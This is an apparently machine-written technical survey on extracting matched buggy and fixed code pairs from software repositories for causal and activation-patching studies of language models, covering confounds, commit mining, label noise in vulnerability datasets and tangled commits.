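# Building minimal-pair datasets from real software repositories for causal analysis of language models

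## Matched code pairs and the causal questions they serve

A minimal pair of programs consists of two pieces of code that differ in one property of interest, usually the presence of a fault, and in as little else as possible. Researchers give both pieces to a language model and compare the results to learn whether the model's answers depend on the fault, and where inside the model the difference arises. Many of the pairs come from software repositories, which keep past versions of a program, so each repaired bug leaves one version with the fault and one without it.

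Take a function that decides whether a customer can afford an item. Its first version compares the two amounts with `>`, so a customer who has exactly the price cannot buy. A developer repairs it:

```diff
 def can_pay(balance, price):
-    return balance > price
+    return balance >= price
```

The developer saves the repair in the repository as a commit, a recorded change with a short message. The listing is the commit's diff. The line with a minus sign appears only in the buggy version, which is the code before the commit, and the line with a plus sign appears only in the fixed version, which is the code after it. The other lines are common to both. A test is a small program that checks behaviour, and one that checks whether `can_pay(5, 5)` returns `True` fails on the buggy version and passes on the fixed one. The two versions return the same result whenever the two amounts differ.

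Before a language model processes this text, software splits it into tokens, which are words, parts of words or symbols. In most models, `>` and `>=` are one token each. The tokens then pass through a stack of layers, often about thirty. At each layer, the model computes a vector of several thousand numbers, called an activation, for every token position. The function above has about fifteen tokens, so a model with 32 layers computes nearly 500 activations for it. In most current models, the activation at a position depends only on the tokens up to that point. The two versions therefore produce identical activations up to and including the second `balance` and can differ only from the operator onwards.

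### Why unrelated programs make a poor comparison

A researcher could skip the pairing and compare a thousand buggy programs with a thousand correct ones from elsewhere. The trouble is confounds. A confound is a property that varies along with the one under study and could produce the result by itself. Write $s(f,b)$ for whatever the researcher measures in the model, with $f=1$ if the program has the fault, $f=0$ if it does not, and $b$ for everything else about the program. Let $E_B$ be the average over the backgrounds of the buggy programs and $E_C$ the average over those of the correct ones. Then

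$$E_B[s(1,b)]-E_C[s(0,b)] = E_B[s(1,b)-s(0,b)] + \big(E_B[s(0,b)]-E_C[s(0,b)]\big).$$

The experiment measures only the sum of the two terms on the right. The first is the effect of the fault, and the second, in brackets, is the difference the two backgrounds would make if no program had a fault.

Function length can be a large confound in vulnerability datasets. In *Mitigating fix reversal*, Bian, Li and colleagues (2026) sorted the training functions of PrimeVul, a dataset of C and C++ functions from security fixes, into five groups by length. The share of vulnerable functions was 0.27% in the shortest group (below 80 tokens) and 9.38% in the longest (above 660). Ranking functions by length alone separated vulnerable from harmless ones about as well as CodeBERT, a small language model for code, did after training on the task. An activation that separates the two groups in such data may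 therefore track length rather than vulnerability.

The project a function comes from also matters. In *Lightweight Vulnerability Detection from Code Metrics and Token Features*, Chiu (2026) trained a simple linear classifier on token frequencies and five size measures, using functions from FFmpeg and QEMU. When both projects were mixed in training and testing, its average precision was 0.642, compared with about 0.456 for a random ranking. A classifier trained on FFmpeg and tested on QEMU scored 0.436, compared with 0.426 for a random ranking, so hardly anything it had learned carried over. This is one small study, and the second classifier had less than half as much training data, so the change of project may not explain the whole drop.

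Programmers also leave traces in their code. In *I Can Find You in Seconds!*, Choi, Tan and colleagues (2025) gave language models one code sample per programmer and asked them to identify who wrote other samples. The best accuracy was 65% among 500 C++ programmers and 68.7% among 686 Java programmers, whereas guessing would be right about once in several hundred tries. The samples were whole files, averaging 92 lines in C++, and a short function presumably contains fewer clues to its author.

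Even when a correct and a faulty program perform the same task, they can differ in many ways besides the fault. *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (Ribeiro, Abdulsattar et al., 2026) shows two solutions to an exercise that asks for the sum of the odd values at even positions. The wrong one, written by a model, steps through the odd positions. It also uses a loop where the correct one uses a single expression, has different variable names, and tests for oddness in another way. Subtracting the average activation of many such wrong programs from that of the right ones captures every one of these differences that recurs across the set. Models do rely on such incidental features. In an example from *UntrustVul* (2025), a vulnerability detector's prediction depended more on the function's signature (13%) than on the vulnerable line (8%).

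In a matched pair, the background $b$ is the same on both sides, so the bracketed term is zero. The two versions of `can_pay` come from the same project, do the same job with the same names, and have almost the same length. Any difference in the model's behavior is therefore due to the operator.

That is still a weaker claim than "because of the fault", because the fault and the token `>` occur together in this pair. A model that reacts only to `>` would look the same as one that reacts to the fault. Separating the two requires a collection of pairs, including some where `>=` is the fault and `>` is the repair.

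### Two kinds of counterfactual

In causal inference, a counterfactual is the outcome the same individual would have had under a different treatment. A researcher can't observe both outcomes for a patient, who either takes the drug or does not, but can observe both for a program by running the model on two versions of it. Bian and colleagues use the vulnerability fix as the treatment. They run a detector $s$ on the vulnerable version $x^+$ and the fixed version $F(x^+)$, then take the difference $s(x^+)-s(F(x^+))$.

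In the first kind of causal experiment, the researcher changes the input and measures the effect on the output. For example, the researcher can ask a model what `can_pay(5, 5)` returns, once with each version of the function in the prompt. If the answer changes from `True` to `False`, the edit caused the change, since nothing else differed. The experiment doesn't show where in the model this happened. A null result is harder to interpret, because the model may not compute the difference at all, or may compute it but not use it for the answer.

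The second sense concerns a changed internal state within a run. In activation patching, as *PatchLens* (2026) describes it, the researcher runs the model on one input, overwrites an activation with the one that another input produces, and checks how the output changes. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) uses the standard non-code example. A model completes "The Colosseum is in" with one activation replaced by its value from a run on "The Eiffel Tower is in". If the completion changes to "Paris", that activation matters for the answer. For `can_pay`, one would run the model on the fixed version, replace the activation at the operator with the one from the buggy version, and see whether the answer shifts towards `False`. A shift would show that this layer and position held enough of the difference between the versions to affect the output.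 Comparing the two inputs alone cannot show this.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, explain that patching establishes that a sufficient path to an answer exists, but not that the path is unique or necessary. An effect measured at one place may also change when another part of the model changes. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, proved for idealised connections that patching one place at a time can miss such interactions altogether. They also directly tested the assumption that effects stay the same, using a well-known circuit in the small model GPT-2. The assumption held up well, with the effect changing by a median of 2.62% of its typical size, though they call this result exploratory.

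Joshi and colleagues also object to the word "counterfactual" for most of this work. In the strict sense, a counterfactual is about one particular run and requires a model of everything that stays fixed while one thing changes. They argue that most published claims are about interventions, meaning how much a given change alters the output on average over a set of prompts. The objection seems less serious for a single run of a network without randomness, because repeating the run with one activation replaced leaves no unobserved factor to guess at. It does matter when a claim about "this activation" becomes a claim about "the model's representation of the bug", because the patched vector holds whatever differed between the two inputs up to that point.

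### What an ideal pair needs

For *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts*, Abdelsalam, Peitek and colleagues (2026) wrote 45 sets of short Python snippets for patching experiments. Some snippets contain a comment or function name that contradicts the code. They conclude that patching needs a localised change, a well-defined contrast in behaviour and aligned tokens. Work on faults also needs a label that can be trusted.

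The two versions should differ in one property. If the commit to `can_pay` had also renamed `balance` to `funds`, a change in the model's output could come from either edit. Abdelsalam and colleagues allowed one or two localised changes per pair.

Labeling one version as faulty requires knowing what the code is meant to do. Here, `>` is wrong only because the shop intends to sell to a customer who has exactly the price, and that intention isn't stated in the function. A test that fails on the faulty version and passes on the other lets a computer check the code against that intention.

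The two versions must also differ in behaviour that researchers can measure. A question about `can_pay(9, 5)` is useless because both versions return `True`. The question has to test the boundary, where the versions differ, and it needs two definite candidate answers so that the researcher can track how strongly the model favours one over the other. It is easy to miss the boundary by accident. When Abdelsalam and colleagues had models write tests for snippets with a misleading cue, up to 15% of the checks used inputs on which the cue and the code agree. The model must also respond to the difference, or there is no change in output to trace, so they kept only pairs that misled at least one of their four models. That is sensible for patching, but it makes the drop in accuracy they report, 39.7 percentage points on average, weak evidence of how often misleading comments do harm in ordinary code.

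Finally, positions in one version must correspond to positions in the other. Patching copies an activation from a position in one run to the same position in another, which makes sense only if that position holds the same piece of code, as it does with `>` and `>=`. If the repair had instead added a check for negative prices on a new line above the `return`, every later token would move down, and copying by position would put the activation for a bracket where the one for a variable name should be. Abdelsalam and colleagues made sure that each change took up the same number of tokens in all four models, and Zhang and Nanda swapped words only for others of equal token length.

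### From sentences to repositories

Minimal pairs come from linguistics. For example, "The cats annoy Tim" and "The cats annoys Tim" differ only in whether the verb agrees with its subject. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022) credits Linzen and colleagues with first using such pairs on language models, in 2016. They took sentences from Wikipedia and changed the number of the verb. The sentences were natural, but the method worked for little besides agreement. To cover much more of English grammar, Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues (2019) found that they had to generate all the sentences in *BLiMP* from templates. *BLiMP* has 67 sets of 1,000 pairs, and the two sentences in each pair are equal in length and differ in at most one vocabulary item. Human judges agreed with 96.4% of the labels.

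The templates produced some odd sentences, such as "Sam ran around some glaciers". Warstadt and colleagues reply that the comparison is still valid because both sentences in a pair are equally odd. *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (2023) criticises the templates for implausible meanings and monotonous structure. Both points seem right. Oddness that both sentences share cannot explain a difference between them, but a model's behaviour on odd sentences may be a poor guide to its behaviour on ordinary ones. Researchers building code datasets face the same choice between natural material and tight control.

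Bian and colleagues trace two forms that the idea took in text classification. Contrast sets are test examples with small local edits that probe where a classifier changes its decision. Counterfactual data augmentation adds edited examples to the training data and changes their labels to match. For example, a film review that called the plot gripping is edited to call it dull, and is then labeled negative. *VISION* (2025) applied this augmentation to code, training vulnerability detectors on functions together with minimally altered copies that have the opposite label. Earlier, in *Counterfactual Explanations for Models of Code* (2021), Cito, Dillig and colleagues started from a model's prediction about a code change at Facebook and searched for a minimal edit that would reverse that prediction. They required the edit to look like something a programmer might write, since a model can change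 its prediction on nonsensical code merely because the code is unlike its training data.

Real repositories contain bugs that programmers made and overlooked, along with the developers' own fixes, so nobody had to invent plausible bugs. This matters for any claim about practice. Bian and colleagues cite earlier work in which detectors that did well on synthetic code did much worse on real code. Repositories also supply far more examples than handwritten datasets do. PrimeVul alone has 4,354 training pairs, compared with the 45 sets written by Abdelsalam and colleagues.

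But a developer who commits a fix wants working software, and has no reason to leave the rest of the function unchanged or keep the token count the same. Some commits mix the repair with unrelated work. Even a commit that contains only the repair seldom looks like the one in `can_pay`. Bian and colleagues show a fix to the code that reads ZIP files in SerenityOS, an open-source operating system. The vulnerable version left the file header's signature out of a length check and did not check two other lengths. The fix corrects the first check and adds the missing ones, so the patched version is longer and its later tokens no longer line up with those of the vulnerable version. In 81.1% of PrimeVul's training pairs the patched version is the longer one, so the two sides differ in length, which the pairing was supposed to hold constant.

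Labels taken from security fixes are less reliable than labels checked by a test. *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model* (2026) cites a 2023 study that found 20 to 71% of labels inaccurate in datasets built from such fixes. It also cites a manual inspection in which many functions were vulnerable only because of how other code calls them, and the function's own text does not contain that context. Sometimes the code that changed also falls outside the model's input. CodeBERT takes in at most the first 510 tokens of a function, and Bian and colleagues found that for vulnerable PrimeVul functions longer than 4,000 tokens, 79% of the fixes lie wholly beyond that point. The model then receives identical inputs with opposite labels.

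## Extracting before-and-after pairs from commit history

Researchers look for commits that fix a fault, extract the changed function as it was before and after each commit, and remove duplicates and unsuitable cases. More careful teams also run both versions to check that the fault appears only in the first. Few candidates remain. *Defects4C* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2025) started with 38 million C and C++ commits whose messages contained a word such as "fix" or "error", and ended with 248 confirmed bugs, about one per 150,000 commits.

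Recovering the two versions is the easy part. Git, the program that most open-source projects use to store their history, links each commit to its parent, which is the state of the project just before. If commit `C` repaired `can_pay`, two commands write out the file before and after the repair:

```
git show C^:shop.py > before.py
git show C:shop.py > after.py
```

A parser then splits both versions of the file into functions, matches the functions by name and keeps those whose text differs. It is harder to establish that commit `C` fixed a fault and that the changed function contained it.

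### Finding the fixing commits

Searching commit messages for keywords takes the least effort. In *Labelling Bug-Fixing Commits with Local Open-Weight Language Models*, König, Goldenits and colleagues (2026) tested this on 34 Java projects whose bug reports people had checked by hand. Their search flagged any message with a form of "fix", "bug", "fixup", "fail" or "correct". On average it found 39% of the known fixes, and only 44% of the commits it flagged were known fixes. A message like "fix flaky timeout in retry test" would be flagged even if only a test changed, while many real repairs have messages without any of the five words. The 44% is a lower bound because a flagged repair counts as an error if nobody linked it to a bug report.

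Links between commits and bug reports don't depend on wording, but they are also imperfect. König and colleagues cite earlier studies which found that many reports filed as bugs were actually requests for new features or restructuring, and that many genuine fixes had no link at all.

Language models identify bug fixes better than keywords do. König and colleagues gave seven openly available models the message and a shortened diff of each commit. With the more detailed of two prompts, a model of 24 billion parameters found 72% of the fixes, and 59% of the commits it flagged were known fixes. The other 41% had no validated bug report behind them, so a dataset built this way still needs a second check. A model five times as large did no better overall. Testing a model only on confirmed fixes can mislead, because the test doesn't penalize false positives. On three other datasets that contain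 only confirmed fixes, the best score went to a small model that calls nearly every commit a fix. That model came last on the projects that also include other commits.

For security faults, researchers can start from the CVE list, a public catalogue of known vulnerabilities whose entries often link to the fix. Wang and colleagues used only entries that name a single fixing commit, because when an entry names several, it is unclear which one removed the fault. This gave them 14,488 commits. The links can be wrong. *Data Quality for Software Vulnerability Datasets* (Croft, Babar and Kholoosi, 2023) found that in Big-Vul, a dataset built from CVE entries, most reports for the Chromium browser led to the wrong code change. Chromium's main repository is not on GitHub, where Big-Vul's builders looked, and the project accounts for 36% of the dataset's vulnerable functions.

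Reverts give more direct evidence. A revert is a commit that undoes an earlier one, usually identified in its message. A developer who reverts a change because it broke something has in effect labelled that change as faulty. *ReDef* (Nam, Kim and colleagues, 2025) collected reverts from 22 large C and C++ projects, keeping only commits that had changed a single function. Developers also revert changes over formatting or policy, and some give no reason, so *ReDef* showed each case to GPT-4o three times and kept it only if all three answers attributed the revert to a defect. This cut 6,257 candidates to 3,164.

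For the clean changes, the researchers took commits from the same projects and periods, and read the messages of up to five later commits to the same function. They excluded a change if any of those messages contained a word such as "revert" or "regression". Filtering with GPT-4o then reduced the remaining 11,807 changes to 10,268. Two of the researchers checked 100 of the defective changes and judged 92 correct, 5 ambiguous and 3 wrong. That is good for mined labels, though they had tightened their criteria after a first pass left 30% ambiguous. They did not audit the clean changes.

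However, ReDef labels changes, and a minimal pair needs a label for each version. GPT-4o classed 1,795 of the defective changes as adding a bug to sound code, so these are usable pairs in which the later version is buggy. Another 1,270 were failed repairs, so both versions are faulty. Among the clean changes, 6,524 are bug fixes and 3,744 have no known fault in either version. Treating all 13,432 changes as pairs of buggy and fixed code would therefore mislabel about 5,000 of them. The 3,744 would still make good controls, because they show how much a model's output changes when the code changes but no fault is added or removed.

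### What the filters remove

In *On the Impact of Code Comments for Automated Bug-Fixing*, Vitale, Scalabrino and colleagues (2026) report how much data almost every one of their rules removed. They started with about 10 million commits that an earlier team had collected from GitHub by keyword. That team had kept 787,178 of them after dropping commits that touched anything besides Java files, created new files or changed more than five files. Vitale and colleagues extracted every changed method (a function inside a Java class) from the remaining commits and applied the following rules in order.

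| Rule | Methods removed | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| No edit to the code itself, or more than 100 edits | 176,413 | Only comments changed, or the commit probably mixes several tasks |
| Duplicate | 87,819 | Copies can leak from training into test data |
| Another method changed in the same commit | about 1.5 million | One method may not contain the whole repair |
| Contains commented-out code | 106,487 | Noise in training |
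| Contains unusual character sequences | 13,245 | Noise in training |
| Contains a TODO or FIXME note | 20,123 | The developer admits that the code is unfinished |
| Same buggy code with different fixes, or the reverse | 12,971 | Contradictory training examples |

The table counts methods rather than commits, so one rule can remove 1.5 million cases from 787,178 commits. A final rule excluded methods under 10 or over 512 tokens, leaving 116,372 pairs. The requirement that nothing else changed accounts for more than three quarters of the removals in the table. Each rule applied only to what the earlier ones had left, so the counts depend on the order of the rules.

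These rules suit the training of repair models, but a causal study could choose differently. Two buggy versions with the same fixed version are a nuisance when training a model to produce fixes, but they are valuable when comparing activations because they show two faults against the same correct code. A FIXME note is a stronger reason for exclusion in a causal study, because a note that appears only in the buggy version reveals which version is buggy.

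Filtering removes many candidates even from established bug benchmarks. For *RXSynth*, Eslamloo and Roy (2026) wanted Java methods that fail with a runtime exception, an error that ends the program unless other code catches it. They began with 3,202 bugs from four benchmarks, Defects4J, Bugs.jar, Bears and BugSwarm, which already match each developer's fix to a recorded failure. Only 938 of the bugs fell within their scope. They excluded bugs whose only symptom was a failed check in a test, as well as checked exceptions, which the Java compiler forces programmers to handle or declare.

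Three more rules reduced the 938 bugs to 161, which yielded 170 method pairs. The first rule required the whole change to lie inside one method, which excluded any fix that also changed a second method or the declaration of a shared field.

Eslamloo and Roy applied another rule to two exceptions that Java programs often throw on purpose, to reject a bad argument or an operation at the wrong time. They kept a pair with either exception only if the fix removed or restructured an unwanted exception. When a fix adds a missing exception, the fixed version throws it and the buggy version does not, so the label would be on the wrong version. Finally, they had the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 confirm that the buggy method could cause the recorded exception and that the fix dealt with the cause.

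Some benchmarks yielded far more pairs per bug than others. Bears yielded 30 pairs from 60 bugs in scope and Defects4J 66 from 142, while Bugs.jar yielded 49 from 488 and BugSwarm 25 from 248. Bugs.jar supplies just over half of the bugs in scope but only 29% of the pairs.

For *Defects4C*, Wang and colleagues first removed repositories that were no longer public, copies of other projects, identical patches, files in other languages and very large diffs, leaving about 9 million commits. They then kept only the commits that changed exactly one function and came from projects with tests to run. This left 76,000 commits, or less than 1%.

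### Confirming the label by running the code

Running tests gives more direct evidence of a fault than a commit message or a CVE link. Wang and colleagues ran the available tests on the code before and after each commit, and found 3,785 commits with at least one test that failed before the change and passed after it. All of these came from the 100 most popular projects, so the drop from 76,000 reflects the limit on projects as well as missing tests.

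Three experts read the 3,785 commits and confirmed only 248 as genuine bug fixes with a relevant test. Some of the others added features or changed an output format. If a developer commits a new feature together with its test, that test also fails before the commit and passes after it. A test can establish that behaviour changed as intended, but someone still has to decide whether the old behaviour was a fault. The experts' agreement on this, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.48 in the first round and reached 0.88 only after they had revised their criteria and discussed the cases again. Of the 14,488 vulnerability commits from the CVE list, 102 had a suitable test, and the experts kept them all.

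Many memory errors don't produce wrong output, so tests that check output miss them. Researchers therefore compile the program with a sanitizer, which adds checks that stop the run on errors such as reading past the end of an array. If an input triggers a sanitizer report on the vulnerable version but not on the patched version, the pair has an execution-verified label.

Large collections usually mix execution-verified labels with weaker ones. *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model* pools 5,705 C and C++ pairs: 1,756 from PrimeVul, 2,541 from other commits that fixed CVE entries, and 1,408 from ARVO. ARVO collects reproducible vulnerabilities found by OSS-Fuzz, which runs open-source programs on generated inputs to find bugs. All the ARVO pairs count as execution-verified, as do 133 of the CVE pairs, which the researchers reproduced under a sanitizer.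 Together these make 1,541 pairs, or 27%. The other 4,164 have a label only because a commit was recorded as a security fix.

An average over the whole set therefore depends mostly on unverified labels. Reporting results separately for verified and unverified pairs helps, but the two groups differ in more than label quality. Over 90% of the verified pairs come from faults that automated testing exposed, while the unverified pairs come from faults that were added to the CVE list, however they were found. If a model does better on the verified pairs, the reason may be cleaner labels or faults that are easier to recognise.

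### How often the labels are wrong

Croft and colleagues found error rates of 20 to 71% in three of the four vulnerability datasets they sampled. They read 70 functions labelled vulnerable from each dataset and checked whether the changed lines were related to the reported vulnerability. The labels were right for 80% of the sampled functions in Devign, which was built from security-related commits in a few C projects, 54% in Big-Vul, and 29% in D2A. D2A uses warnings from a static analyser, a tool that flags suspicious code without running it, and labels a function vulnerable if its warning disappears after a fix. Most of those warnings were false alarms. Only Juliet, whose programs were generated to contain known flaws, had no wrong labels in the sample.

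Risse, Liu and Böhme (2024), in *Top Score on the Wrong Exam*, repeated the exercise with 100 functions from each of three datasets and were stricter. They judged 47% of the labels correct in Devign, 39% in Big-Vul and 65% in DiverseVul, a newer collection. They offer two explanations for the large gap on Devign. The one that fits better is that Croft and colleagues accepted doubtful cases as correct, including functions that merely call a vulnerable one, whereas Risse and colleagues did not. Much of the disagreement is therefore about what the label should mean. Risse and colleagues also suggest that Croft and colleagues counted functions labelled safe, whose labels are more often right, but Croft and colleagues state that they examined only functions labelled vulnerable.

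Each cause of wrong labels produces a different kind of bad pair. If the commit was not a security fix, the "vulnerable" version has no known fault. This accounts for 54% of the wrong labels that Risse and colleagues found in Devign. In Big-Vul and DiverseVul, it is more common that the function changed only to accommodate a fix elsewhere. For example, if a developer fixes a buffer overflow by passing the buffer's size as a new parameter, every function that calls the changed one must change too, and a simple mining script labels them all vulnerable. Such changes account for 38 to 66% of the wrong labels, depending on the dataset. The remaining 8 to 31% come from edits unrelated to the fix, such as altered spacing.

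Suppose a share $q$ of the pairs contain the labelled fault, and the fault changes some measurement by $\Delta$ on average. If the other pairs contribute nothing on average, the measured effect is $q\Delta$. With the 39% that Risse and colleagues found in Big-Vul, that would be about two fifths of the real effect. But the other pairs can also differ in a consistent way. If a hundred of them each add a parameter to a function, a probe could learn to detect the added parameter instead of the fault.

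The label on the fixed version may also be wrong, because it means only that developers removed one known fault. Croft and colleagues found functions in Big-Vul that were labeled "safe" in one commit and "vulnerable" in a later one, even though their text was identical. Nobody had noticed the flaw at the time of the first commit.

### Functions without a determinate label

Even a perfect record of who fixed what would leave a problem. Among the 300 functions that Risse and colleagues inspected, 151 really were the source of a vulnerability, and in none of the 151 could the inspectors establish this from the function alone. One of their examples comes from TensorFlow Lite, a machine-learning library, where a function divides the size of an input by the number of pieces requested. Reduced to its core, and with two invented callers, it looks like this:

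```c
int slice_size(int input_size, int num_splits) {
    return input_size / num_splits;
}

int unchecked(int n, int k) { return slice_size(n, k); }
int checked(int n, int k)   { return k > 0 ? slice_size(n, k) : -1; }
```

Dividing by zero crashes the program. If an attacker can choose `k` and the program uses `unchecked`, then `slice_size` is part of a vulnerability. If every call goes through `checked`, the crash cannot happen. The text of `slice_size` is the same in both programs, so neither a person nor a model could work out the label from it.

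Let $B(f)$ be the set of situations in which a function $f$ misbehaves, where a situation includes its arguments, the results of the functions it calls and any global settings. Let $R$ be the set of situations that can arise in the actual program. Then

$$f \text{ is vulnerable in the program} \iff B(f)\cap R \neq \varnothing.$$

A dataset of isolated functions keeps $f$ but discards the information about $R$. In the study by Risse and colleagues, the missing information was the possible arguments in 40 to 47% of cases and the behaviour of another function in 43 to 52%.

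They also tried the reverse, taking 90 functions labelled safe and looking for a plausible program in which each would be vulnerable. They found one for 82. This result is less damaging than it sounds, because almost any C function that follows a pointer will crash if a caller passes a null pointer, and most programmers would blame the caller. The finding for the 151 vulnerable functions is more serious, because they are labelled vulnerable even though the code in the dataset isn't enough to establish that.

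Ordinary bugs pose the same difficulty when the missing context is the programmer's intention. Vitale and colleagues give the example of a method consisting of `return sorted(list)`, which is correct only if capital letters should sort separately from small ones. Whether the operator in `can_pay` is correct also depends on what the programmer intended.

Using pairs avoids part of the problem. Suppose a developer repairs `slice_size` by adding a check for zero inside it. The fixed version then misbehaves in fewer situations than the buggy one, so $B(f_{\text{fixed}})\subset B(f_{\text{buggy}})$, whatever the rest of the program does. We can therefore say which version is safer even though we can't say whether either one is vulnerable on its own. This makes measuring the difference between the two versions better justified than training a classifier on single functions.

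The comparison becomes uncertain again when the patch and the dangerous operation are in different functions. *AutoTrace* (Zibaeirad, Vieira and Zimmermann, 2026) describes a vulnerability in the font library FreeType where the patch adds a bounds check to one function, but the out-of-range read happens three calls later, in another file. Someone who sees only the patched function can tell that a check was added, but not whether it was necessary. Risse and colleagues cite an earlier study in which the patch and the dangerous operation were in separate functions for about a quarter of vulnerabilities.

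Discarding commits that change several functions, as PrimeVul does, removes many functions that changed only to accommodate a repair elsewhere, but it doesn't solve this problem. The filter tests where the developer edited, so it would keep the FreeType check if nothing else in the commit had changed. *Beyond Function-Level Analysis* (2026) makes the same point with a fix that looks trivial within its function and makes sense only to someone who knows how other code runs concurrently.

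Some newer work changes what the label records. The tool in *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* (2026) reports the conditions under which a function would be vulnerable, rather than a yes-or-no answer. Zibaeirad and colleagues released 771 pairs that keep the chain of code from the attacker's input to the dangerous operation. This restores much of $R$, but the chains come from their own automated system, which found the exact dangerous statement in 75% of cases on a separate benchmark. The inputs also span several functions, which makes them longer and harder to use for patching.

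### Which faults survive

The filters mostly keep small, local mistakes such as a wrong operator, a missing null-pointer check or the wrong variable in a call. They remove faults whose repair needs a new parameter, a new field, a new file or coordinated edits in several places. These include most design errors and many faults in how parts of a program share data. The remaining examples are convenient for activation patching because they come closest to the ideal pair, but a mechanism found in them may be specific to faults that a developer can repair in one place.

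A dataset's scope rules can exclude even simple bugs. Eslamloo and Roy's dataset would exclude a Java version of `can_pay` because the method returns the wrong answer without crashing, so the only symptom is a failed check in a test.

Length limits have a similar effect. Vitale and colleagues used a limit of 512 tokens, but in another dataset, ReDef, 48 to 65% of the C and C++ functions are longer than that, depending on the tokenizer.

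Each way of confirming a label introduces its own selection bias. Tests exist mainly in popular, well-kept projects whose old versions still build. Sanitizers detect memory errors and a few related faults, so they would never report a missing password check. Reverts presumably favour faults that someone noticed soon after the commit, before later work made the change hard to undo. One dataset can therefore contain two very different populations. In *Defects4C*, 61 of the 102 vulnerabilities are memory overflows, compared with 5 of the 248 ordinary bugs. Some of that difference is inherent to vulnerabilities in C, but an average over all 350 faults would not describe either group.

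The 170 Java pairs are also unevenly spread across exception types. In 87 of them, the exception comes from using a null reference as if it were an object. This failure is common in Java generally, so the filters may not have caused the imbalance. Still, an effect averaged over all 170 pairs largely reflects missing null checks. Four of the seven exception types have fewer than 15 pairs each, and the rarest has 8, too few to tell whether a model treats it the same way.

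## How much of a fixing commit is the fix

A commit that repairs a fault may also make many other changes. A commit that mixes the repair with unrelated changes is called a tangled commit. An incidental edit is any difference between the versions before and after the commit that is not needed to remove the fault.

### Labelling every changed line

In *A Fine-grained Data Set and Analysis of Tangling in Bug Fixing Commits*, Herbold, Trautsch and colleagues labelled 289,904 changed lines from 3,498 commits that repaired 2,328 bugs in 28 Java projects. Earlier work had checked by hand that these commits fixed bugs. Four people independently put each line into one of six categories: bug fix, test, documentation, whitespace, refactoring (restructuring that leaves behaviour unchanged) or unrelated improvement. A label counted only if at least three people agreed.

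The abstract estimates that 17 to 32% of all changes in a bug-fixing commit repair the fault. For production code (the program without its tests and examples), the estimate is 66 to 87%. The discussion section gives higher ranges, 22 to 38% and 69 to 93%. The upper ends of these ranges count every disputed line as part of the fix.

The two estimates differ because they have different denominators. Of the 72,774 lines labelled as bug fix, 71,343 are in production code, so leaving out other files hardly changes the number of repair lines, but it halves the total from 289,904 to 144,863, mostly by removing tests. The share of repair lines therefore rises from 25.1% to 49.2%. Adding a test along with a fix is good practice, so most of the "tangling" in the lower figure is harmless.

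The 49.2% is still below the range of 66 to 87% because it pools the lines of all commits, while the range describes a typical commit. Suppose the fix makes up 3 of 4 changed lines in one commit, 4 of 5 in another and 10 of 91 in a third. The median commit is then 75% fix, but only 17 of the 100 changed lines belong to a fix. In the real data, the median for production code is also 75%, and large commits lower the pooled share in the same way.

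The pairs use functions from production code, so tests never enter the data, and a script can strip comments and normalise whitespace. Excluding those lines leaves about 102,600 in the counts of Herbold and colleagues. Of these, 70% repair the fault and 10% do something else. The labellers disagreed on the other 20%, with at least one choosing "bug fix" for each line. For 12 to 35% of bugs, the repair also includes a refactoring or an unrelated improvement in production code. Keeping only commits that change a single function does not exclude these cases, since the extra edits may be in that same function.

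Careless labelling explains little of the disagreement. From the rate at which one labeller differed from the other three, Herbold and colleagues calculated that random slips would leave at most 5,844 production lines without a consensus. The actual number was 25,151. People often disagree about what belongs to a repair, even when they understand it completely. The study gives the example of a call that crashes if `a` is null, which a developer can repair in two ways:

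```diff
-    a.foo();
+    if (a != null) {
+        a.foo();
+    }
```

```diff
+    if (a == null) {
+        return;
+    }
     a.foo();
```

Both repairs add the same check, but only the first diff includes the call. In that diff, the line `a.foo()` changes only in its indentation, so a filter that discards whitespace changes would treat it as untouched, even though the repair consists of moving the call inside a condition.

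Results for Python projects are similar. In *HaPy-Bug* (Przymus, Fejzer and colleagues, 2025), three annotators labelled each changed line in 793 fixes. They labelled 24.7 to 29.6% of the lines as bug fixes, depending on how the team had collected the bugs. Another 2.1 to 2.6% combined a repair and a refactoring. These mixed lines make up 7 to 10% of the lines that contribute to a repair, and removing whole lines can't separate the repair from the refactoring.

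Language models have not yet replaced the human labellers. In *Agentic Repository Mining*, Härtel (2026) had three models relabel 212 lines from the Java study, and they matched the human label in 46 to 58% of cases. None of the three was among the strongest models at the time. The test was also hard, because the human labellers had reached no consensus on 42 of the lines, and the expected answer for those was "unclear", which the models almost never gave. Härtel examined 34 of the mismatches by hand and attributed 18 to overlapping categories. For example, a test that checks the fix could be labelled "test" or "bug fix". The models were plainly wrong in only 6. Many of the overlaps would not matter to someone who has already removed the tests.

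Some bug benchmarks already separate the fix from the rest of the commit. In Defects4J, unrelated changes were removed by hand, while Bugs.jar relies on the commits being clean enough. Eslamloo and Roy's Java pairs draw on both, so how well they isolate the fix probably varies with the source.

### Four ways to be minimal

Once the unrelated lines are gone, it is still not obvious what the smallest repair is. The following function should add up all the prices, but it skips the first:

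```python
def total(prices):
    s = 0
    for i in range(1, len(prices)):
        s += prices[i]
    return s
```

A test checks that `total([3, 4])` returns 7, but the buggy version returns 4. A developer could fix this by starting the range at 0, by looping over the prices directly with `for p in prices:` and `s += p`, or by keeping the loop unchanged and returning `s + prices[0]`. All three repairs pass the test.

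| Repair | Tokens removed or added | Syntax-tree edits | Edits needed to pass the test | Properties changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start the range at 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 of 1 | Whether the first price counts |
| Loop over the prices | 15 | 9 | 2 of 2 | The same, and the style of the loop |
| Return `s + prices[0]` | 5 | 4 | 1 of 1 | The same, and the result for an empty list |

A syntax tree is the structure a parser builds from code, with a node for each statement, expression and name. The third column counts the nodes each repair inserts, deletes or relabels. The fourth shows whether part of the repair would be enough on its own. No part of any of the three repairs is enough, even though one repair changes seven times as many tokens as another. The second repair needs both of its edits because undoing either one leaves a variable undefined.

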